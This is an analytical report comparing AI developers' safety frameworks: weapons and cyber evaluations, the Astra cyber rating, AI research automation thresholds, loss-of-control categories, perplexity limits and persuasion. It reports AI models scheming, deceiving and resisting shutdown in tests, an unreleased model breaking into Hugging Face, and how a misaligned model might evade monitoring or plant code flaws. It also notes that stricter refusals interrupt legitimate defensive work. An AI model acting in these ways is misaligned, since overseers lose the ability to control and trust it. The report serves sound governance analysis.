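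The trial also used models from mid-2025, so we can't infer much from its results about newer ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra before its release in September 2026 and recorded the highest scores it had seen on its virology test. It is unclear whether higher scores make novices more successful. A trial with novices is also of little use for assessing the Critical and CB-2 levels, where the concern is a new weapon and the user may already be an expert.

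The trial gives some reason to doubt that expert-level answers to written questions lead directly to success in the laboratory. OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change its High rating for Astra.

### Where the evaluation effort goes

Astra's system card roughly shows how OpenAI divides its effort among the Tracked Categories. It lists eight current tests for biological and chemical weapons, plus the two that OpenAI is retiring. It also lists six automated tests for cybersecurity and five for AI self-improvement. Weapons and cyberattacks thus account for 14 of the 19 current tests.

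The two categories also received extra scrutiny. OpenAI's experts supervised long attempts by Astra to break into real software, and the security company Irregular ran three further sets of cyber tests. SecureBio examined the model's knowledge of biology and its ability to carry out biological tasks.

These counts come from one model and one company, and they are a crude measure of effort. The test of rarely written-down knowledge has 60 multiple-choice questions, while the cyber experts watched Astra work on a single browser for 41 hours. OpenAI also tests for many problems outside the Tracked Categories. For example, it checked Astra for misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and tested how the model responds to conversations about self-harm.

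Weapons and cyberattacks therefore seem to receive more evaluation effort than AI self-improvement does. It is unclear whether they receive more than misaligned behaviour does. The imbalance is clearer for harms that develop across society after release. For instance, OpenAI thinks many risks from manipulation are better handled by monitoring how people use a model than by testing it before release.

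### Does severity justify the focus?

The obvious reply to this criticism is that weapons and cyberattacks could be exceptionally destructive. OpenAI believes that a new biological agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions of people, and that society would have few defences. The Frontier Model Forum says that CBRN weapons could let people with limited resources do widespread and irreversible harm, and that one cyberattack could disable several essential services at once. A company that waited for evidence of real attacks before testing for these risks would act far too late.

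This is a good reason to list such risks, but it does not show how much attention a company should give them, because expected harm depends on probability as well as severity. An attack that would kill five million people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year has an expected toll of 5,000 deaths a year. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is five. Nobody has the evidence to say which probability is closer to the truth, and the share of the risk due to AI is even more uncertain.

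Even with a reliable estimate of each risk's size, a company would not know how to divide its testing budget, because another test is worth running only if the result could change what the company does. A ninth biological test might add little to the first eight, even if biological weapons were the largest risk. Some large risks may call for monitoring or public policy, and testing before release may do little to address them. The claims that weapons and cyberattacks receive too much attention, or the right amount, are therefore both unproven.

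The lists suggest that severity and measurability both matter. OpenAI removed nuclear weapons from its Tracked Categories, which it would not have done if severity alone decided what to include. Anthropic's main thresholds include none specifically for cyberattacks, though they surely would if the deciding factor were ease of testing. The criticism that developers choose risks because they are easy to measure fits OpenAI best, because OpenAI made measurability a condition.

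### How a cyber rating restricted a release

The best argument for measuring a risk is that the result can force a company to act, as happened with OpenAI's cyber category in 2026. In February, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Six months later, while testing Astra, it could no longer rule out the Critical level.

OpenAI announced this on 7 August, the day after reaching that conclusion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

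The evidence for the final rating came from real software as well as benchmarks. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, but were not allowed to offer ideas. In 29 hours, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

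Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its protections in place), and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the company had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system was enough. On 1 September, it decided that Astra met the threshold.

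OpenAI released the model two days later, with restrictions. Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features at first, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders later. For everyone else, it trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including cyber-defence.

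The rating was only one cause of the delay. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The restrictions on Astra's cyber features are easier to attribute to the rating, because they address the abilities that led to it.

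The rating did not stop Astra's development altogether, and OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after the first warning. Still, OpenAI had decided in 2025 that a model with these abilities would need stronger safeguards, long before it had a commercial reason to argue otherwise. It has no equivalent level for nuclear weapons or persuasion. If a future model did alarmingly well in either area, OpenAI's leaders would have to decide how much to hold back after the product was already finished.

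## AI research automation as a risk category

AI research automation is the use of AI models to build better ones, such as by writing code, designing experiments and judging the results. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic list it as a risk because it could lead to other dangerous abilities faster than companies and governments can prepare for them. The research does no harm in itself, unlike help with a nerve agent or a cyberattack.

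### Why list a capability that harms nobody directly?

Safety frameworks depend on having enough time between a warning and the danger. Suppose a company's tests suggest that its models are a year away from a dangerous level, and the company needs eight months to build the safeguards. If AI research then becomes three times as fast, the models reach that level in four months, when the safeguards are half finished.

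In OpenAI's cyber category, about seven months passed between the first model that OpenAI treated as High and the first that it rated Critical. At five times that pace, the same progress would take about six weeks.

Faster AI research would also produce bigger jumps in ability between scheduled tests. In its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models for every three months of progress in fine-tuning (the further training that follows a model's main training run). Under its current framework, Google may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if progress becomes too fast for its safety buffer.

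*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) says that Google included AI research in the first version because models skilled at it might help to spread other models with dangerous abilities, or might cause AI capabilities to escalate too quickly to manage. Google now describes this capability as a "cross-cutting risk factor", meaning it could make several kinds of severe harm more likely. OpenAI worries that if AI research were automated, its oversight would no longer be good enough to find and reduce new risks, including the risk of losing control of the AI system.

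Theft is also a more serious problem for this category than for most others. A thief with enough computing power might use a stolen model that can do AI research to build models with abilities the stolen one lacks, whereas a stolen model that is good at chemistry would only help with chemistry. This is why Google recommends stronger protection of model weights for its AI research levels than for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation.

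Some AI company employees warned in a 2026 statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They thought that governments and companies might need a way to gain time, and that competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone.

Automating AI research can speed up progress, which leaves companies less time to build safeguards and to notice dangers their tests have missed. This category arguably counts the same dangers twice, since a model built with the help of automated research still has to pass the tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks, like any other model. But those tests protect people only if the company has safeguards ready when a model fails them, and they cover only the dangers the company has thought of.

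A better objection is that AI could speed up safety research too. If models helped equally with dangerous abilities and with safeguards, the company in the example above would finish its safeguards in under three months, with time to spare. But some of the preparation would be harder to speed up. Legislatures would still need time to pass laws, and hospitals would still need time to train staff and buy equipment.

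Automated researchers would also need computing power for their experiments, which may limit how much they can speed up AI research. In October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the whole industry was short of computing power and that Google's supply that year depended on decisions he had made in 2024 (Big Technology, *Far from RSI?*). This is a good reason to doubt that progress would suddenly become many times faster, but a threefold acceleration would be enough to disrupt a company's safety plans.

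### How the category entered the frameworks

In May 2024, Google listed machine learning research and development (R&D) as one of the first four risk domains in its safety framework, alongside autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Dragan and colleagues said at the time that existing models could not pose severe risks in these domains. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page gives the dates of three later versions of the framework. The framework still covers AI research.

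Anthropic added a threshold for autonomous AI research in October 2024. A model could reach it by doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, or by dramatically speeding up AI development.

In April 2025, OpenAI split AI self-improvement from its older model autonomy category. It explained that the main danger was a rapid acceleration that would be hard to track, and that it used different tests to measure this ability than it did for other kinds of autonomy.

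Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic named automated AI research as a risk in their safety frameworks, according to METR's December 2025 survey. Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42 and Naver did not, though some may have revised their frameworks since. xAI and Naver did name loss of control, which is one of the harms automated research might cause. The omission matters most at Meta and xAI, because they compete to build the most capable models and have the same reasons as their rivals to automate AI research.

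### The thresholds compared

Some of the thresholds concern what a model can do, and others concern how much it has sped up research.

| Threshold | What it concerns | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Effect on researchers | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 |
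| OpenAI, Critical | Ability or pace | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Pace | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate as a result |
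| Google, automation level 1 | Ability | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost |
| Anthropic | Pace | The rate of AI progress has doubled, the increase has lasted, and AI is the cause |

OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3. At the Critical level, a step of that size would take four weeks, so OpenAI must think it took about 20 weeks in 2024.

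A threshold based on ability can warn a company early, because the company can test a model before putting it to work. But it is difficult to choose tests that represent a whole job. A model might solve every well-defined problem in an evaluation and still be poor at deciding which problem deserves a month of expensive experiments. Google's automation level therefore sets a high standard, since a model would have to replace all of Google's capability research teams, including any undocumented work they do.

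A threshold based on pace avoids that difficulty, but the company can confirm that a model has reached it only after the acceleration has begun. For this reason, OpenAI calls its fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator. If it waited three months to be sure the speed-up would last, its models would by then have advanced as much as they would in fifteen months at the 2024 rate.

Google allows itself to judge both of its levels partly by how much AI has sped up its own research. This experience is unusually good evidence because Google doesn't expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. However, outsiders can't easily check this evidence. Google can't judge weapons risks this way, because an attacker may work much harder than its testers to get dangerous help out of a model.

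At the High level, OpenAI requires only strong security for a model that can speed up AI research, with no special protections against misuse by customers. OpenAI treats this level mainly as a sign that it should complete large investments in safety research and security before its models reach the Critical level.

OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level. Google, by contrast, can keep developing a model that reaches either of its research levels if it judges that the weights are secure enough, but it must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk use inside the company. For the acceleration level, Google recommends security comparable to level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For the automation level, it recommends level 4, even though the extra security may slow innovation.

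Google explains the gap between accelerating research and automating it by how much a thief would gain from stealing the model's weights. It expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's tools and ways of working, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. A model that could replace whole research teams would be much more useful by itself.

### How fast is "substantially accelerating from historical rates"?

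Google's acceleration level depends on a comparison with the past, but Google doesn't say which period it means or how large an increase counts as substantial. Data from the research organisation Epoch AI show how much these details matter. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. It has since kept rising by roughly 15 points a year, which implies a rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024.

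| Baseline | Points a year during that period | How today's 15 points a year compares |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | About 8 | About 90 per cent faster |
| April 2022 to April 2026, assuming 8 points a year in the first half and 15 in the second | About 11.5 | About 30 per cent faster |
| Since April 2024 | About 15 | No faster |

Given the same models and scores, an assessor who used the earliest baseline could reasonably say that progress had accelerated substantially, while one who used the latest would find no acceleration.

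A baseline that moves forward each year can also hide a gradual acceleration, because each increase becomes part of the next baseline. Suppose that progress rises from 15 points a year to 20, then to 27, then to 36. Each increase is only about a third, which an assessor might not call substantial, yet the yearly rate has more than doubled overall. OpenAI avoids this problem by always comparing with 2024.

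A large acceleration meets Google's threshold only if AI caused it. The increase in 2024 had other likely explanations. In April 2025, OpenAI said it could release better models more often because advances in reasoning added new abilities with less training than before. Human researchers could have made those advances with little help from AI. So an assessor who chose the earliest baseline would still need evidence that AI had done enough of the research to account for the increase.

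A steady rate of progress can also hide a large contribution from AI. Suppose progress would have slowed from 15 points a year to 10 because the easiest improvements were running out, but AI assistance kept it at 15. Progress would then be 50 per cent faster than without AI, but it would not meet Google's threshold because it would not have accelerated from its historical rate.

To measure AI's contribution properly, a company would have to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI. It could give some teams AI tools and withhold them from others, but the teams would share code and ideas, and few companies would want to slow down some of their researchers.

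Anthropic's doubling test is clearer about the size of the increase. The 90 per cent rise in Epoch's index falls just short of a doubling, whatever caused it. Anthropic still has to decide what to measure and how much of any increase to attribute to AI. OpenAI's threshold, a fivefold speed-up, is much further away. If the baseline were 15 points a year, the index would have to rise by 75 points a year.

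### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured in 2026

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Yet Anthropic also found in September that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of progress.

A calculation shows that these findings can both be true. If researchers' time is the only limit on progress, and the work Claude leads takes up none of it, researchers do only 74 of every 100 units of work themselves, and progress is about 35 per cent faster. For progress to double, Claude would have to lead half of the work. The real effect could be smaller, because people still supervise Claude and experiments still need computing power, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

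The 26 per cent figure may also be too high because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they may too readily count Claude as leading it. The figure is a share of activity, so it may give too much weight to routine tests relative to important discoveries. If Claude led many small projects that nobody would otherwise have done, its share would rise without much effect on progress.

The share of research work that AI does may be a poor measure of how much it speeds up progress. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its systems in May 2026. If writing code had been the main obstacle to better models, progress should have sped up several times over. Researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to finish and work out what the results mean.

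Still, Claude's share of the work rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so a finding of no doubling in September may not hold for long. Anthropic will need to repeat the measurement often.

OpenAI chose a different milestone, an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, it announced that it had built one. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security, a cybersecurity news site, reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

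OpenAI set this milestone as a goal for itself, and it doesn't correspond to either level in the framework. Although an intern sounds less capable than the mid-career engineer in the definition of High, OpenAI can run many copies of the system at once, and a researcher with 20 tireless interns might get more done than one with a single experienced assistant. To decide whether a model is High, OpenAI has to estimate the model's effect on researchers' work, which a list of tasks the model can complete doesn't show.

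OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Depending on how capable that system is, it could meet the definition of Critical, which includes fully automated AI research. OpenAI would then have reached one of its main research goals and, under its 2025 framework, would have to halt further development unless it had already specified adequate safeguards. Several companies are trying to automate AI research, while none is trying to build a biological weapon, so they have more reason to interpret the thresholds for research automation generously than those for biological weapons.

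### Has Google reached its threshold?

Google has also said that AI is speeding up its research. In an interview with the *Financial Times* in late November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, credited recursive self-improvement with helping to produce the company's latest models. In this process, AI helps build better AI, which is then more useful for building the next version. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reported that Kavukcuoglu also intended to keep human oversight of the process because of concerns about losing control.

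Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind said in September that a feedback loop was beginning to appear in the company's work, with models helping to develop other models, as Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reported. This is more ordinary than a model rewriting itself without help, which the term "AI research automation" can suggest.

A large improvement to one part of AI development can have a small overall effect. According to Playtech, Google's AlphaEvolve system improved a piece of code used in training Gemini, Google's main family of models, by 23 per cent. This shortened training time by only about 1 per cent, presumably because that code accounts for a small part of the process. Many such improvements could add up, but the 23 per cent figure is a poor measure of how fast AI research is moving.

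Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the total effect, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) pointed out. He also did not attribute all of the progress to AI. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he said that much of the improvement came from investments and decisions Google DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier, and that there had been no sudden change.

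Google's rapid releases are weak evidence of acceleration too. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after making Gemini 4 Argon widely available. But the four recent Gemini 4 models serve different purposes, so Google could have developed them side by side. Google had also fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company can often catch up faster than the leaders can move ahead. Its framework doesn't specify whether "AI progress" means Google's own progress or the whole industry's, and the two could differ a great deal this year.

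Google's formal assessment is more informative than the interview. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google said it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, would approach three levels. These concerned cyberattacks, biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight, according to thezvi's newsletter article *Gemini 4 Argon*, which quotes the summary. Neither research level was among them, although Google had also assessed how far it had automated its own AI research. The assessment predates Carbon and the models that followed it.

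Kavukcuoglu therefore wasn't announcing that Google has reached either level. The automation level seems the less likely of the two. In October, Pichai told Big Technology that "we are pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, though he said AI agents were already working alongside researchers on parts of model development.

The acceleration level is harder to rule out. Kavukcuoglu has in effect said that people are using Google's models to speed up AI development, which is part of the definition. Google would also have to show how much faster progress had become and how much of the speedup was due to AI. Unless it chooses a baseline and publishes the figures, outsiders will have no good way to tell whether it has reached this level.

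## Loss of control and how it entered the frameworks

OpenAI and Google list AI research automation partly because it could produce systems people cannot control. Loss of control is also a risk in its own right, because people could lose the ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system that human researchers built. Developers have found this risk harder to fit into their frameworks than weapons or cyberattacks, because the danger may come from the model's own tendencies, even without a malicious user.

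### Why a model's tendencies are hard to turn into a threshold

A company that sets a threshold for biological weapons assumes that an attacker already wants to do harm, so it only has to ask how much the model would help, which is known as uplift. If a model pursues an aim its developers did not intend, there may be no attacker and therefore no uplift to measure, so the company needs to know what the model tends to do as well as what it can do.

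Tendencies are harder to test than abilities. A tester can learn whether a model can write a working cyberattack by asking it to try, but learning whether it would ever attack a system unasked requires watching it in many ordinary situations. Suppose a model works against its operators in one task out of every 100,000. A test of 10,000 tasks would miss this about nine times in ten, yet a company that gave the model ten million tasks a month would see about a hundred cases a month. The model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use.

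Safeguards against misuse matter most when a company releases a model, because attackers then get access to it. But a misaligned model could do damage earlier, while the company is training it or using it internally. For example, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was still unreleased.

Developers have mostly dealt with these difficulties by assessing models' abilities instead of their tendencies. A model that can't work for long without direction, hide what it is doing or get around monitoring is unlikely to escape human control, whatever its tendencies. This reasoning works well for weak models, but once a model has those abilities, the developer needs evidence about how it behaves.

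### OpenAI's autonomy categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of its framework, appeared in December 2023 and had a tracked category for "model autonomy", the ability to act without direction. The document contained little about alignment, the effort to make models pursue their developers' intended aims. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the AI Lab Watch blog, criticized its one "extremely frustrating sentence on alignment".

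OpenAI split up the category in April 2025. It kept AI self-improvement on the tracked list, partly because that ability "could also create new challenges for human control". It made long-range autonomy and autonomous replication Research Categories, alongside sandbagging and undermining safeguards.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the change added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities. The list did get longer, but less of it was binding. OpenAI had tracked autonomy as a whole in 2023, but after the update it tracked only the part concerned with AI research.

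Research Categories have no thresholds, so no test result in one can by itself require OpenAI to hold back a model. If a test showed that a model could copy itself to outside servers and earn enough money to keep running, OpenAI could decide to add a safeguard, but the category would not require one.

Zvi objected to this status in the newsletter article *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI had called the threat models immature, but he replied that autonomy was emerging quickly and that a new benchmark, RepliBench, had just shown that models were close to autonomous replication. He wanted OpenAI to track both autonomy and replication "at the top level". He also rejected the view, which he attributed to the framework, that replication is not worrying enough unless someone can identify a specific harm that would come with it. He thought that a company that defends itself only against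 moves it can describe in detail will fail, especially against an autonomous system.

RepliBench weakens the claim that nobody can measure replication, but it doesn't settle whether replication meets OpenAI's criteria. Under those criteria, a risk is measurable only if tests for it closely track severe harm, and a model that copied itself might then do nothing harmful. Zvi's broader objection is harder to answer. The criteria also require an identifiable causal pathway, and if a model were better at planning than its developers, they could hardly expect to work out in advance how it would cause harm.

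OpenAI's one binding rule about misalignment requires protections before wide internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, no other category triggers such protections. The choice makes some sense, since a model that is bad at hacking is easier to contain. But a misaligned model might not need to hack. If a company lets it write and merge code, for example, it could plant a flaw using the access it already has.

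The review still judged the 2025 framework better than the first, because the new one prominently covered misalignment during internal use. It mainly criticized OpenAI for not specifying how confident the company must be that its safeguards work. It called the result "totally inadequate", especially for misalignment.

### Google's merged domain

Google's first framework covered autonomy, and by September 2025 the company was also addressing misalignment directly. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* reported that the update that month covered the risk of a model trying to stop people from shutting it down or modifying it. Axios noted that some recent models had schemed and deceived people in test scenarios to achieve their goals.

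Google treated misalignment as a separate, exploratory domain until April 2026, when version 3.1 of its framework combined it with machine learning research. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, suggests that the two risks probably have similar threat models and need similar safeguards. There is a good case for combining them, because a model that does a company's AI research has access to the code and training methods behind the next model, and so would be unusually well placed to weaken human control.

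However, the merger left a gap in the thresholds. The domain's critical capability levels (CCLs) concern only AI research, while its threshold for stealth and situational awareness is a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which is a lower tier. A model that was extremely good at evading oversight but mediocre at AI research would therefore not need a safety case.

The GovAI post, which gives its author's view rather than GovAI's, calls this TCL's definition "notably vague". It criticises Google for not explaining which evaluations would decide whether the company can rule out a serious loss of human control, and considers this arguably the most important TCL to get right. It also says that Google's new governance section does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

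A threshold that counts as reached unless Google can rule out the danger has the advantage of putting the burden of proof on the company. If Google's tests are poor, it should find the danger harder to rule out and act sooner. But this works only if Google has to specify what evidence would be enough. Otherwise, one assessor could rule out the danger after a few reassuring tests, while another might not after hundreds.

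Google's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon shows how uncertain the results can be. If the assessment's level for evading oversight was the stealth TCL, Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the point at which the company could not rule out a loss of control. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it gives outsiders little idea of how dangerous Argon is.

### Anthropic's test of use

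Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much access it has. This suits the risk better than a test of ability alone, because the damage a misaligned model can do depends on what people have let it control. The same model might be fairly harmless as a chatbot answering tax questions and very dangerous when managing a company's servers.

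A threshold of this kind also lets Anthropic keep a model below it by limiting the model's access, even if Anthropic could not prove that the model was well aligned. But access tends to grow one permission at a time, and each step may look too small to call for a new assessment. Anthropic would therefore have to keep checking how its staff and customers use a model long after the first tests.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models. The GovAI post recommends that Google do something similar, and notes that Anthropic has promised to seek outside review of its reports under certain conditions. Such a report can consider a model's abilities, its behaviour in tests and the access people have given it together, which is useful for misalignment because none of these is enough to judge the risk by itself.

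### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, citing the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. It said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI described its new safeguards as part of a wider tightening of standards, not solely a response to the incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI was also concerned that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models improve.

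Thresholds are meant to settle in advance what a company will do, so it is strange to rewrite a framework because models are crossing them. But OpenAI had left much of the top level undecided. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out in 2025 that the company hadn't worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

OpenAI had apparently not published a new version by the end of November, so the categories of April 2025 remained in place. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* announced that the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned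 behaviour throughout training.

If OpenAI writes these practices into the new framework, misalignment may no longer need its own category. The company would have to argue that every frontier training run is safe, whether or not the model had reached a threshold for hacking or research. That would remove the main weakness of the 2025 rules, which require OpenAI to protect against a model's misbehaviour only if the model is skilled enough at cyberattacks.

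### Limits on general intelligence

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a more radical change in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The industry could raise these limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The post recommends setting the thresholds by perplexity, used alongside other evaluations.

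Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. To test it, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

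A lower score means better predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of this score. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Jakub Pachocki from earlier that month, gives the company's scores on its internal code. The percentages below are his figures converted to the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

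| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Next expected leap | About 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Unknown |

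The last row shows why OpenAI wants a threshold that names no particular harm. Pachocki expects transformative abilities in that range, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. A danger nobody can describe would not meet OpenAI's 2025 criteria, because it has no identifiable pathway to harm and no test that tracks it. A limit on perplexity would still apply, which would partly answer the objection, from both Zvi and Collman and colleagues, that developers prepare only for dangers they can foresee.

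The proposal also covers a kind of loss of control that the misalignment categories leave out. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding. People might approve its decisions without being able to tell whether they were good.

OpenAI thinks the first threshold should mainly require developers to show that they can monitor their models. Pachocki suggests a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

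The most serious problem is that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. If the industry had set a perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4 in 2023, that limit might have allowed nearly all of this progress. Other evaluations would have to catch such gains, so someone would still have to decide what to test for.

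Comparing companies' scores would also be difficult. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and a model that uses longer tokens has more to predict per token, so its score can look worse. Measuring the score per character would correct for this, but developers also train on different data. OpenAI's rivals can't use its private code as a test, and a public test might leak into their training data. Microsoft's AI chief made a similar objection about comparability, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, but that matters less here because an inaccurate model can still be dangerously capable.

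Text is never fully predictable, so there is also a minimum score that no model can beat, and nobody knows what it is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this minimum. If he is right, evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability. Neither OpenAI post gives a human score, so perplexity alone can't show how far a model is ahead of people.

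Perplexity still has an advantage over computing power as a basis for limits. According to Zvi, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity observed that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power would not account for those gains, but perplexity would reflect them when they improved pretraining.

PYMNTS noted that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date for one. He wants shared rules for evaluating models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range to be in place by the time developers first use those models. That may leave little time, because the gap from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and OpenAI's scores improved unusually fast in 2026.

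## Persuasion, dropped by OpenAI and added by Google

A model could weaken human control by convincing its supervisors to trust it, without breaking into any system. People could also use a persuasive model for scams, propaganda or political campaigns. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a severe risk from December 2023 until April 2025, when it removed the category from its framework. Five months later, Google added a similar risk, harmful manipulation, to its own framework.

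### OpenAI's four levels

In its first framework, OpenAI rated how persuasive a model was by comparing it with human persuaders. Strong persuasion is usually rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a long private conversation or a polished podcast, but a model could make any content as persuasive as its skill allows at almost no cost.

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What OpenAI expected to follow |
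|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible effects, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Significant help to biased journalism, voter-turnout campaigns and typical scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
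| Critical | Enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place. By April 2025, OpenAI had published findings for GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and several other systems. If it followed this rule, none of them rated above Medium for persuasion. Zvi estimated that an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, was about halfway between Low and Medium.

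The scale has a wide gap between Medium, the level of an ordinary stranger, and High, the level of someone who can change a whole country. A champion debater or a professional fundraiser would fall somewhere in between. The definition of High requires an empirical comparison, but the experiment is hard to imagine because a national leader's influence depends on fame, allies and timing as well as on skill with words.

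### Why OpenAI removed the category

OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It said it would also restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and keep investigating misuse, including influence campaigns.

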